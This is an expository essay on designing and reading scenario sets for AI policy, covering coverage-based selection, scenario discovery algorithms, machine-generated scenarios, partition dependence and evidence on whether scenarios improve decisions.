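
### Showing every pairing

Another approach is to decide what the set must include. Seeve and Vilkkumaa note that maximizing the distance between scenarios can omit values that participants thought plausible and relevant. Their method finds the smallest set in which every value appears at least once. Among sets of that size, it selects the one whose least consistent scenarios are as consistent as possible. They used it to choose scenarios for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization.

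For yes/no questions, requiring each answer to appear in at least one scenario is too weak, because a scenario where every answer is "no" and another where every answer is "yes" would be enough. A stronger requirement is that, for any two uncertainties, all four combinations of answers appear somewhere in the set. Readers would then see scenarios with and without an accident, both when models are downloadable and when they are not. Four scenarios can meet this requirement for three yes/no uncertainties, five can for four, and six can for up to ten.

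Adding a sixth scenario raises the limit from four uncertainties to ten. In one scenario, every answer is no. Across the other five, each uncertainty has the answer yes exactly three times, and no two uncertainties have the same three scenarios. There are ten ways to choose three scenarios from five, so the limit is ten. Any two groups of three overlap, so both answers are yes in at least one scenario. Neither group contains the other, so each answer is also yes in a scenario where the other is no. Both answers are no in the first scenario.

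For the committee's five uncertainties, this could give the scenarios 00000, 10011, 11001, 11100, 01110 and 00111. In 11001, an accident happens even though nobody can download the best models, and in 01110, anyone can download them and no accident happens. The set therefore no longer has a built-in argument against open models.

Covering every pairing of answers takes two more scenarios and reduces contrast, because some scenarios now differ from each other on only two uncertainties. It also adds only four pairings, since the four-scenario set already showed 36 of the 40 possible across the ten pairs of uncertainties. If the missing four are politically important, the two extra scenarios may be worth adding. Otherwise, the committee could keep four scenarios and warn readers which uncertainties always change together. Showing every combination of answers to any three uncertainties would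 take ten scenarios, which is too many for most public meetings.

### Starting from a policy's failures

None of these methods takes into account what the committee wants to decide. In scenario discovery, which researchers at RAND developed in the early 2000s, analysts start with a proposed policy and search for the conditions under which it fails. Lempert (2012) argues in *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses* that scenarios showing a policy's vulnerabilities could be especially helpful in contentious policy debates. As in defence planning, opponents don't need to agree on probabilities first.

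ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, describe the steps. Analysts run a simulation model many times while varying all its uncertain inputs. They mark the runs that matter, for example those in which the policy misses its target. An algorithm then looks for a simple description of the inputs that produced these runs, such as "fast progress and downloadable models". That description becomes the scenario.

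Coverage and density measure how good the description is. Ter Horst and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the share of marked runs that fit the description, which is narrower than a set's coverage of plausible futures. Density is the marked share of the runs that fit the description.

Suppose the committee tests a licensing law in all 32 futures and it fails in nine. Eight futures combine fast progress with downloadable models, and the law fails in seven of them. That description has a coverage of 78 percent (seven of the nine failures) and a density of 88 percent (seven of the eight futures it fits). If the committee shortens it to "fast progress", it fits sixteen futures, and the law fails in eight of them. Coverage rises to 89 percent, but density drops to 50 percent because the law works in the other eight.

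The most common algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It begins with a box around all the runs and repeatedly trims off the thin slice whose removal most improves the result. It then checks whether putting any slices back would help. The analyst sees the whole series of boxes and picks one. An older alternative, CART, repeatedly splits the runs in two and gives a single answer. Both produce only boxes with sides parallel to the axes, so they describe slanted boundaries badly.

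ter Horst and colleagues tested whether an algorithm that can draw slanted boundaries, HHCART(D), does better. They replaced the simulation model with known shapes, so that they could compare each answer with the truth. Each shape had 10,000 points and a blurred edge.

| Shape | Algorithm | Coverage | Density | Regions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated rectangle | PRIM | 79% | 80% | 1 |
| Rotated rectangle | CART | 70% | 86% | 3 |
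| Rotated rectangle | HHCART(D) | 80% | 84% | 2 |
| Barbell | PRIM | 68% | 93% | 2 |
| Barbell | CART | 77% | 90% | 4 |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 88% | 79% | 1 |

The new algorithm gained little on the rectangle, even though a slanted boundary should have suited it. On the barbell it found one region, but describing that region took four inequalities, each combining several inputs. A weighted sum of growth, fuel prices and investment risk that must stay below 2.5 is much harder for a legislator to discuss than "fast progress and downloadable models". Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the best choice.

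Both shapes were simple, and the researchers picked the PRIM boxes by hand. They also judged how understandable the results were by counting regions and rules instead of testing them with users.

Analysts can combine this approach with the search for contrast. Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues did so for three African river basins in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (2016). The committee might choose three very different futures from the nine in which its law fails, instead of three versions of the same failure.

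The larger obstacle for AI policy is getting people to agree on a simulation model. Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser (2024), in *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering*, demonstrate their method on a fictional protest movement and assume that everyone involved accepts the model. Opponents in an AI debate would probably argue about the model first, because it would have to include someone's view of how fast AI improves and how companies respond to regulation.

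### Sets that machines generate

Recent systems automate more of the work, including writing the storyline. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents a program that searches for chains of events. An analyst lists the possible events, their conditions and effects, and each actor's goals. The program keeps chains in which the events connect and the actors have reasons for what they do. It then returns one story for each different ending it can reach within a fixed number of events.

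Polyscene treats two endings as different even if they differ on only one uncertainty, and it returns every ending it can reach. Its sets therefore cover as much as the model and the event limit allow, but they can include scenarios that differ very little. If all 32 of the committee's futures were reachable, it could return all except the one the committee already expected.

In one case, Abdelwahed and colleagues gave the program the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and asked which of the 15 pairs could go to war. There are 32,768 conceivable combinations of pairs at war. With a limit of five events, the program returned eight. Across those eight, five different pairs fought. Three of the five did fight by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the other ten pairs went to war.

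This is less impressive than it sounds, because Abdelwahed and colleagues ran the program years after the starting date and chose the six countries when they already knew where the wars had been. They present the comparison as an illustration, not as a separate test. Some of the stories are also strange. In one, Ukraine appeals to Iran for help against Russia before Russia attacks, and in another, Iran masses forces against Ukraine and strikes it. These events pass the program's formal test of plausibility, but few diplomats would take them seriously.

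The second case was about how shipping disruptions might affect a manufacturer's stock of parts. The Suez Canal set included container lines diverting to a longer route, as they did from December 2023, but because of a blocked canal rather than attacks on ships in the Red Sea. The set missed the factory stoppages of January 2024 because, in the model, a stoppage took more than five events to reach. When water was low in the Panama Canal, one shipping company moved cargo across the country by rail. No scenario could include this because the model did not include the railway.

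A language model can supply the expert judgements. Ross and Ross had Gemini 3 Flash Preview play all five experts on a panel about Germany's energy transition. The simulated experts had to state their positions, challenge one another and then agree. They settled on 15 uncertainties with three values each, which makes over 14 million combinations. They also scored how each value of one uncertainty affects each value of every other. That comes to 1,890 scores, far more than most human panels would have time to discuss. Anyone can use the full transcripts, which exceed 250,000 words, to check how the panel reached a particular score.

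Ross and Ross then vary the scores at random, with larger changes where the panel was less confident, and measure how often each scenario remains consistent. This is a useful way to test whether a scenario depends on a few exact numbers, but a poor way to test whether the panel was right. All five experts come from the same model, so they may share a mistaken assumption that small random changes to the scores won't reveal. Ross and Ross mention that a different model could play each expert, which would help if those models make different mistakes.

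Other researchers use mathematical searches that need neither a simulated panel nor a list of events. In *Scenario search*, Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues (2025) look for sets that are diverse, plausible and comprehensive at the same time. They report advantages over two-axis matrices, standard story types and clustering, but they tested their method on Schelling's model of segregation, a deliberately simple simulation of how neighbourhoods divide. *Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions* presents a method that aims to save experts' time by requiring relatively few numerical judgements from them.

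Automation makes it easy to redo a set when conditions change or someone disputes an assumption. A committee could rerun the analysis during a hearing, using a critic's scores in place of its own. Getting people to accept the result is harder. The leaders of NASA's Johnson Space Center rejected scenarios that their own colleagues had written, and a committee would find it even easier to dismiss the work of five simulated experts.

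### What the calculations leave open

All of these methods start from a list that someone has already written. The committee's five questions leave out jobs, military uses of AI and the possibility that investment collapses. A trade unionist will find that the four scenarios differ clearly on those questions but not on the ones she cares about. Adding a question about jobs doubles the number of combinations to 64, and the best set of four may then be quite different.

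The list also affects how much each concern counts. If the committee replaces its question about companies with three similar ones, about companies, countries and chip makers, two scenarios that differ only in how concentrated the industry is can appear to differ in three ways. A participant who gets a favourite concern onto the list three times triples its influence on which scenarios the computer selects. Analysts can correct for this by weighting the questions differently, but people who disagree about what matters will also disagree about the weights.

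A difference in the code also doesn't guarantee that readers will see a difference. In their work on the protest movement, Steinmann and colleagues warn that analysts cannot assume people will see model-generated scenarios as diverse. The committee's scenarios 11100 and 11011 differ on three of the five questions, yet a reader might remember both as the one where a few companies race ahead. Two scenarios that differ only in whether an accident happens might seem very different, especially if the accident is vivid. The committee can check this before publishing by giving the stories to a dozen people who have not seen the codes, asking them how the stories differ, and comparing their answers with the table.

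## How the make-up of a set changes what people think likely

If the committee publishes its scenarios without saying how likely each one is, readers will still form a view, and they may base it on the set itself. If half the stories end in disaster, some readers will think disaster is about 50% likely, although the writers may have picked those stories only because they differed from one another. Psychologists have measured how a list of possibilities affects judgements of likelihood, mostly with questions about weather, shares and job applicants.

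### The pull of an even split

A person who knows nothing about the ten candidates for a prize may reasonably give each a one-in-ten chance. Psychologists call this starting point an ignorance prior. But people can divide up the same question in more than one way. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, compared two wordings of a question about the weather. The first, how likely Sunday was to be hotter than any other day next week, brings two possibilities to mind, yes and no, and suggests a probability of one half. The second, how likely it was that the hottest day next week would be Sunday, brings seven days to mind and suggests one seventh. Both questions have the same correct answer, but people's estimates moved towards the probability that the wording suggested. This is partition dependence, the tendency to judge an outcome more likely when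 it is split into more of the listed possibilities.

The original studies were small. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of them, which had between 42 and 144 participants each. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 603 Americans. Half saw yes/no wordings, which always suggest 50 percent, and the rest saw wordings that suggested a longer list.

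| Event | Even split across the longer list | Average answer, yes/no wording | Average answer, longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 14% | 32% | 27% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse league | 14% | 28% | 25% |
| IBM rises more than 29 other leading shares | 3% | 20% | 18% |
| The warmest day of the week is a weekday | 71% | 57% | 67% |
| An applicant gets one of ten jobs for 100 people | 10% | 60% | 48% |

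All five averages differ in the predicted direction. The weekday question is a useful check because its longer list suggests a higher number than the yes/no wording, and people did give higher numbers. The last question shows that the effect does not require complete ignorance, since participants had read part of a recommendation letter calling the applicant cheerful, bright and hardworking, but somewhat set in her ways. Most of the effects were smaller than in 2003, though. The difference for IBM was small enough to be due to chance, and the lacrosse result depended on which statistical test the researchers used. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT, which keeps an online atlas of replications, lists it as "mixed".

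Ding and Feldman's replication did not reproduce one result. Fox and Rottenstreich had offered people a choice between $10 for certain and $50 if a particular share rose more than any other in an index of 30. With the yes/no wording, 23 percent took the gamble, compared with 11 percent with the other wording. In the replication, the figures were 21 and 24 percent. Fox and Rottenstreich had promised to pay some participants according to their choices, while Ding and Feldman paid everyone a flat fee, which may explain the difference. Alternatively, a list may change the probabilities people write down more than it changes their choices. That would be reassuring for scenario designers, because legislators vote on policies and seldom state probabilities.

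Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, studied a procedure closer to a scenario set. An analyst gives an expert a list of events covering every possibility and asks for the probability of each. In five studies, people's answers leaned towards giving every event the same probability. Fox and Clemen think people start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

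*Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) cites similar findings for professional forecasters, lawyers, options traders and doctors, along with a few studies that found the opposite pattern. Two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that letting people answer with a range instead of a single number does not solve the problem.

The lists in the experiments covered every possibility, whereas scenario writers usually say that their stories are only examples. Participants also had to give a number, and readers of scenarios don't have to. Both differences probably weaken the effect on a careful reader of scenarios. But most readers know less about AI in 2035 than about next week's weather, and partition dependence is strongest where people know least.

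### How large the effect could be

Suleymanov describes a simple model by Robert Clemen and Canan Ulu, in which a reported probability is a weighted average of the person's own belief and an even split. Applied to a scenario set, it gives

judged probability = *w*(*k*/*n*) + (1 − *w*)*p*.

Here *p* is the probability a reader would give an outcome without seeing the set, *n* is the number of scenarios in the set, *k* is the number that contain the outcome, and *w* is the weight the reader gives the set, from 0 (ignores it) to 1 (relies on it alone).

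Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, so *p* = 0.10, and *w* = 0.3. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured *w* for AI scenarios.

| Scenarios with a catastrophe | Judged probability |
|---|---|
| None of four | 7% |
| One of four | 14.5% |
| One of six | 12% |
| Three of six | 22% |

A reader who sees three catastrophes among six scenarios ends up with an estimated probability of catastrophe 7.5 percentage points higher than a reader who sees one among four, without having learned anything new about AI. The gap is *w* times the difference between the two shares, 0.3 × (0.50 − 0.25), and it is the same whatever estimate the two readers shared beforehand.

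In this model, a set leaves this reader's belief unchanged only if one scenario in ten contains a catastrophe, which is impossible in a set of four. If none of the four contains a catastrophe, the judged probability falls to 7 percent, and if one does, it rises to 14.5 percent. Even an honest writer will therefore make an unlikely event seem too likely or too unlikely with any set small enough to remember.

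Writers could add a line saying that something else might happen. If the reader counts that as a fifth possibility, the judged probability drops from 14.5 to 13 percent. But people tend to give catch-all categories too little weight. Fox and Clemen connect their results to older experiments with fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. When researchers removed some causes from a diagram of why a car won't start, people, even car mechanics, moved far too little probability to "all other problems".

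Suleymanov proposes a different formula. If *π* is the person's real belief about an event, the reported probability is *π* raised to a power λ, divided by the sum of the same quantity over every event on the list:

*πᵢ*^λ / Σ *πⱼ*^λ.

People report what they believe when λ is 1 and an even split when λ is 0. As an illustration, again with λ = 0.7, consider a set of four scenarios in which people believe the catastrophe has a 10 percent chance and the other three are equally likely. They would report about 13 percent for the catastrophe, close to the 14.5 percent from the weighted average.

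The formulas disagree sharply about very unlikely events. Suppose a reader puts the chance of human extinction at 0.1 percent before reading a set of four scenarios, one of which describes it. The weighted average puts the reader's estimate afterwards at 7.6 percent, and Suleymanov's formula puts it at 0.6 percent. Only the weighted average, then, predicts that a single extinction scenario will greatly alarm sceptical readers.

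Suleymanov tested his formula on data from an earlier experiment about coin flips. Using a single value of λ fitted the data better overall than assuming that people report their beliefs accurately, but it fitted worse for some lists. He concludes that λ probably varies with the list, because people are surer about some ways of dividing a question than others. *w* probably varies too, so even a good measurement from one scenario set might not apply to another.

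### Unpacking an outcome

Listing the ways an event could happen, which psychologists call unpacking, also makes the event seem more likely. Suleymanov cites an experiment in which many people would pay more for insurance covering hospital treatment for "any disease or accident" than for insurance covering treatment for "any reason", even though the second covers everything the first does and more.

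The leading explanation is support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994. It holds that people judge how likely an event is by comparing the support that comes to mind for it with the support for its alternatives. Listing the forms an event could take brings more support to mind than describing it in general terms. A reader may therefore judge "an AI catastrophe" less likely than "an engineered pandemic, a collapse of the power grid or a loss of control over AI systems", even though the general phrase includes all three. Fox and Clemen found that what comes to mind cannot fully explain partition dependence, so a set with three catastrophe stories may affect readers through both the number of stories and their details.

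The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, ran an exercise that resembles scenario planning. He had experts imagine in detail various futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the possible futures added up to about 100 percent before the exercise. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 percent, although only one of the futures could happen.

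Tetlock's explanation is that a vague idea, the break-up of Canada, turns into a series of specific events: Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario, and Alberta explores closer ties with the United States. Each step is easy to picture and believe, and the further people follow the story, the harder they find it to remember that events could go another way.

According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*, more detail increased the inflation, and scenarios of change produced more of it than scenarios in which things stayed the same. Experts were more affected than educated amateurs. The most affected were the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and question their own views. Foxes usually forecast better than hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory, but hedgehogs avoided this error because they dismissed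 the stranger scenarios.

Scaling the probabilities back to a total of 100 percent does not remove the distortion. Suppose an expert first gives the status quo 70 percent and three kinds of upheaval 30 percent between them. After imagining the upheavals, he raises their share to 88 percent but leaves the status quo at 70, for a total of 158. Dividing each figure by 1.58 brings the total back to 100, but it leaves the status quo at 44 percent and the upheavals at 56. According to LeCompte, foxes tended to make this kind of correction when Tetlock pointed out their mistake, while hedgehogs tended to return to their original numbers.

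Caplan reports that the exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because experts raised their probabilities for events that never happened. The evidence for this is weaker, because LeCompte describes it as limited and the upheavals experts imagined mostly didn't happen in either of Tetlock's topics. Where drastic change did occur, the same exercise would have moved experts in the right direction. But the totals above 100 percent are an error whatever happens, because they are inconsistent.

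Tetlock's finding seems to conflict with Fox and Clemen's, since knowledge made people more vulnerable in his study and less vulnerable in theirs. The studies may have measured different effects. People who know little about a subject have little except the list to rely on, so the number of items on it matters more to them. Experts can see how each story might come true, so the stories themselves persuade them. If so, the number of catastrophes in a scenario set would affect an AI researcher less than a member of the public, but a technically detailed catastrophe would affect the researcher more.

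### Wider ranges

Scenario planners reply that people start out too sure of themselves and need to consider a wider range of outcomes. *Unpacking the Future* reports that when people give a range they are 90 percent sure contains the true value, it typically does so only 50 to 60 percent of the time. The paper suggests drawing people's attention to the nearer dates before a distant one. For example, people give a wider range for three months from now when they are reminded that one month and two months from now come before it.

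Schoemaker (1993) ran two experiments on whether scenarios have a similar effect and two on whether people's beliefs were coherent. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) summarises the results on confidence. Schoemaker's participants were MBA students who chose their own strategic issues and forecast quantities such as profit margins and market share. After using scenarios, they widened the ranges around their forecasts.

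Schoemaker concluded that the method seems to work by using the conjunction fallacy to offset overconfidence. People commit this fallacy when they judge a combination of events more likely than one of the events alone. "An AI treaty collapses in 2031 after inspectors find a secret data centre" cannot be more likely than "an AI treaty collapses in 2031", but it sounds more convincing because it supplies a reason. A scenario consists of many such combinations. If it makes a neglected future seem more plausible than it is, it may bring an overconfident manager closer to the right level of doubt.

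This is clever, but the two errors may not be the same size. A manager who gave a future a 1 percent chance when 10 percent was right might raise the estimate to 10 percent or to 40. Tetlock's experts went well past the point where the errors would have cancelled out.

Other researchers have not consistently found that scenarios lead people to widen their ranges. Phadnis and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek in which psychology undergraduates forecast things such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades. Those who read one or more scenarios became more confident than a control group. Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges for some other reason. They also knew more about their topics, which could explain the different results.

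Phadnis and colleagues then tested professional planners. In two workshops, transport experts judged whether to make particular investments in roads, railways and ports, before and after working with several scenarios. More than half of the individual judgements changed in each workshop, but overall confidence did not. In the workshop with the finer scale, it averaged 0.811 before and 0.814 after. This study also had no control group, and it measured confidence in investment judgements rather than the width of forecasts. Still, the results make it hard to claim that scenarios reliably correct overconfidence.

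### The scenario in the middle

A set may also act as a forecast when its stories fall in an obvious order. Ian Wilson warned that readers label three scenarios "low", "medium" and "high". The middle one then looks like the writers' best guess, and the outer two look like the margins of error. Shell's planners had the same impression after trying sets of different sizes. The evidence for this effect comes from practitioners' experience and is weaker than the evidence for partition dependence.

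If the effect is real, writers can change the apparent forecast without changing their own views. Suppose a set has three scenarios, with AGI arriving in 2030, 2040 and 2060. A reader who settles on the middle scenario will expect AGI in 2040, and one who takes the average will expect it in about 2043. If the writers replace the 2060 scenario with one for 2028, those dates move to 2030 and about 2033. A campaigner who wanted the public to expect AGI soon could do this while truthfully saying that the set made no forecast.

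Removing the middle scenario can also distort people's forecasts, because each remaining extreme may make the other seem more extreme. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues report two experiments in which people forecast the demand for products and the level of a stock market index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. People who had also seen the opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts than people who had seen only one, although the second scenario should have made no difference because the two describe separate worlds. A worst case for AI may therefore seem worse beside a utopia than it would alone, and readers may overestimate how much damage a policy has to prevent.

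The two-axis method avoids an obvious middle because its four scenarios form a square instead of a line. This works only while readers keep both axes in mind. If the debate is mainly about the speed of AI progress, they may line the scenarios up from slowest to fastest and look for a forecast between the second and the third.

### The argument over attaching probabilities

If readers will assign probabilities to scenarios anyway, experts could assign better ones. Climate scientists debated in *Nature* in 2001 whether experts should do so. The year before, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions, called them all equally valid, and declined to say how likely any of them was. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected that policymakers need to know both the consequences and the likelihood of a danger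 to judge how serious it is. He argued that if experts did not estimate the likelihood, people with less expertise would.

To show how this could go wrong, Schneider combined emissions scenarios with different estimates of how strongly the climate responds to emissions, and treated the combinations as equally likely. The share that crossed an assumed danger threshold depended heavily on which estimates he included. This is the same problem as partition dependence, but it comes from a calculation rather than a reader's intuition. Readers can also easily mistake "equally valid" scenarios for equally likely ones.

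Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probabilities suit natural systems better than societies, because scientists can repeat measurements of natural systems. Emissions depend on choices that people have not yet made, and people may choose differently after reading the scenarios. The two researchers feared that Schneider's approach would hide uncertainty behind artificial expert opinion.

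Both arguments apply to AI. A committee deciding how much to spend on defences against AI-designed pathogens needs some idea of how likely such pathogens are. But the chance that an AI treaty is in force in 2035 depends partly on what that committee and its foreign counterparts do. Giving the treaty a 15 percent probability might discourage the officials who could bring it about.

Schneider's side can answer part of this objection with conditional probabilities. Experts can estimate the chance of a serious accident if a licensing law passes and the chance if it does not, without estimating how likely the law is to pass. These estimates also let legislators compare the two options. This approach does not help with choices by foreign governments or AI companies, which the committee cannot control.

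Experts should also give probabilities to broad classes of futures, such as all those in which progress is fast and no treaty exists, rather than to detailed stories. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. An eleventh such step would add detail but make the story less likely. Experts can still use a story as an example of a class, but they should remind readers that the probability applies to the whole class.

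Another objection is that numbers make experts seem to know more than they do. Friedman et al. describe critics who say that precise estimates add arbitrary detail to foreign policy analysis, make subjective judgements look rigorous and encourage overconfidence. To test the first complaint, they rounded hundreds of thousands of forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to the rough categories that phrases such as "likely" express. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, so the detail was not arbitrary. This is the best evidence for Schneider's side, but the tournament covered only events that organisers could check within a few years at most, so the result does not show that anyone can tell a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2045 from a 30 percent chance.

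### Probabilities over AI scenarios

AI organisations are similarly split. British government analysts gave no likelihoods for their five AI scenarios, while the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, asks a standing panel of AI experts to divide probability among three scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a useful assistant that has not transformed society. In the rapid one, it outperforms any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cancer treatments by itself. The moderate scenario lies between these two. In the panel's 2025 results, experts on average gave the rapid scenario 23 percent and the slow one 28 percent, leaving about half for the moderate one.

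Without these numbers, a reader might assume the three scenarios were equally likely and give rapid progress 33 percent, ten points more than the experts did. But a list can sway experts too. If their answers followed the weighted-average model with *w* = 0.3, their underlying belief in rapid progress would be (0.23 − 0.10)/0.7, or about 19 percent, and in moderate progress about 56 percent. The true correction could be zero, since experts know the subject well and may have thought about the question long before they saw the list.

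The institute could find out by giving half the panel the original question and the other half a version that divides rapid progress into two scenarios, one in which AI research speeds up but the economy barely changes and one in which both change quickly. If the second half gave rapid progress a noticeably higher total across its two scenarios, anyone quoting the 23 percent would also have to mention how many scenarios were on the list. A similar test, with a new extreme scenario at one end, would show whether the experts favour moderate progress because they think it likely or because it is in the middle.

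An average can also hide the disagreement that made scenarios necessary. If half of a panel gives rapid progress a 5 percent chance and the other half gives it 41 percent, the average is 23 percent, which nobody on the panel believes. In a contested debate, publishing each camp's probabilities for the same scenarios, along with its reasons, is more useful. Readers can then see that one camp expects AI systems to automate AI research within a few years and the other doesn't, and can ask what evidence would resolve the disagreement.

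## Whether scenario sets lead to better decisions

Scenarios can distort people's sense of what is likely and still help them choose a sensible policy. Few researchers have tested whether scenarios improve decisions. For a 2014 paper, Phadnis and colleagues searched the literature and found only three experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement, all with student participants. They also found a field study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster and earned more, but successful companies may have more time and money for planning. Later experiments measured decisions more directly, with conflicting results.

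### A fishery with a disputed yield

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked participants to recommend a fishery management strategy that would meet several objectives under great uncertainty. Everyone used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore many varied strategies, but one group's tool used scenarios and the other's used forecasts.

The Center for Research on Environmental Decisions' *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, a project plan written before the results, describes the task in more detail. Participants would set catch limits for years ahead, knowing that scientists disagreed about the sustainable yield, which is the amount of fish boats can take each year without shrinking the stock. One adaptive strategy would satisfy the conflicting objectives over a wide range of possible yields, but it would not be obvious to participants.

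In this experiment, a strategy was robust if it performed well over the full range of uncertainties. The table below illustrates this with invented scores for a fixed catch limit, set at the experts' best estimate of the yield, and an adaptive limit that starts lower and changes after each survey of the stock. The last column assumes probabilities of 10, 80 and 10 percent for the three yields.

| Strategy | Low yield | Expected yield | High yield | Average score |
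|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 10 | 95 | 70 | 84 |
| Adaptive limit | 65 | 80 | 80 | 78.5 |

The fixed limit does best in the most likely future and on average, but it ruins the fishery if the yield is low. The adaptive limit is the robust choice because it never scores below 65.

Participants who used scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often than those who used forecasts. Whether that makes their decisions better depends on how far anyone can trust the probabilities. If the 10 percent chance of a low yield is right, the adaptive limit gives up 5.5 points on average in exchange for protection against that outcome. If the true chance is above about 18 percent, the adaptive limit also does better on average. Experts' probability estimates about AI differ by far more than the eight percentage points between those two figures, which makes robustness a reasonable standard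 for AI policy.

The two groups explored the strategies in similar ways and differed only in what they chose. Gong and colleagues think this was largely because the scenario group paid more attention to worst-case futures. The project plan had predicted a larger benefit, that scenarios would help people design better options. A forecast with a well-described worst case might therefore have worked just as well.

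### Transport experts and flexible plans

The transport workshops that Phadnis and colleagues ran came closer to real decisions. American planning agencies picked experts from freight companies, government and universities, and told them that their advice would inform investments for the next 30 years. Each expert read one scenario and discussed it with others who had the same one. They then judged the proposed investments for that scenario by dividing 100 points among them and vetoing one to three as wasteful. Afterwards, the groups presented their scenarios and votes to one another. The experts filled in the same questionnaire before the workshop, after working on one scenario, and after seeing all the scenarios.

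A single scenario had a large influence on experts' judgements of investments at a workshop for an ocean port, where 71 percent of the judgements changed after the morning session. When a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63 percent of the changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47 percent across all investments. When it had found an investment wasteful, 69 percent became less favourable, compared with 53 percent overall. Experts who started out completely certain changed only about 36 percent of their judgements.

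This matters for any public meeting that divides scenarios among small groups to save time. If half of a citizens' panel spends the morning on an AI accident and the other half on a collapse in AI investment, the two halves may favour different policies by lunch because of how the organisers assigned the tables. Everyone should work through the other scenarios before voting. Even then, lobbyists and campaigners who arrive certain of their views will probably change them least.

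The third workshop, at a federal transport agency, measured whether several scenarios led experts to prefer more flexible plans. The 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ports.

| Strategy | Share of choices before | Share of choices after |
|---|---|---|
| Least flexible: carry out specific projects | 65% | 50% |
| Second | 15% | 15% |
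| Third | 12% | 23% |
| Most flexible: allocate money without naming projects | 7% | 11% |

The shift fits the fishery result, since a flexible plan is one way to cope with several futures. But the workshop had no control group, and the questionnaire drew attention to how flexible each strategy was, so experts may have guessed which answer a scenario exercise was supposed to produce.

The experts still chose the least flexible strategy half the time. Phadnis and colleagues suggest this was because American roads and bridges were in such poor condition that the experts wanted specific repairs whatever the future held. Legislators who think current AI law is dangerously weak may similarly want a specific rule in every scenario, and a scenario set may not persuade them to wait.

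### When a best case and a worst case do harm

*When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) found that opposing scenarios made decisions worse. In the experiment, 68 business students saw graphs of past demand for six phones and tablets, forecast demand for the next week, and then divided a limited production capacity among the products. Demand for every product varied randomly around a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

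One group saw only the graphs. The other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, worded mildly for one group and strongly for the other. In one phone's pessimistic scenario, for example, a dispute with a supplier threatened to make demand "somewhat lower" in the mild version and "significantly lower" in the strong one.

| Information | Students | Average forecast error (units) | Expected total sales (units) |
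|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs only | 23 | 16.9 | 665 |
| Graphs and mild scenarios | 23 | 24.3 | 628 |
| Graphs and strong scenarios | 22 | 23.4 | 643 |

The best possible plan would have sold 696 units. When Goodwin and colleagues replaced the students' forecasts with ones from a computer program and adjusted the production plans to match, the three groups no longer differed significantly. The scenarios had therefore done harm by making the students' forecasts worse.

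Students seem to have believed whichever scenario matched the latest point on the graph and discounted the other, so the scenarios gave them a reason to treat a random movement as a real change. People read too much into the latest figure even without scenarios. For products with steadier demand, the researchers' statistical model implies that when demand in the last week was 10 units above average, students without scenarios raised their forecasts by about 11 units and students with scenarios by about 15.

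Something similar could happen with AI. A committee that reads a rapid-progress scenario and a stagnation scenario may treat the rapid-progress one as confirmed if an impressive new model came out that week, but may prefer the stagnation one if a large AI company has just missed its revenue target.

The students still rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in making forecasts. Organisers who judge a scenario exercise by feedback forms could therefore conclude that it helped even when it did harm.

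The task was unfavourable to scenarios, however, because nothing was going to change and any story about change could only mislead. AI capabilities have not varied randomly around a constant level, and a committee that relied on past averages would have made worse mistakes than these students did. The experiment is better evidence about how people choose between two opposing stories than about whether they should read them.

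### Framing, habit and forecasting skill

Scenarios may also reduce framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. A legislator might support an inspection system described as catching nine dangerous AI models in ten but oppose the same system described as missing one in ten. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced their framing bias and had a more positive effect than traditional planning tools on the quality of their decisions, which the students rated themselves. The framing result is more useful than the ratings, because people can be pleased with a method that has misled them.

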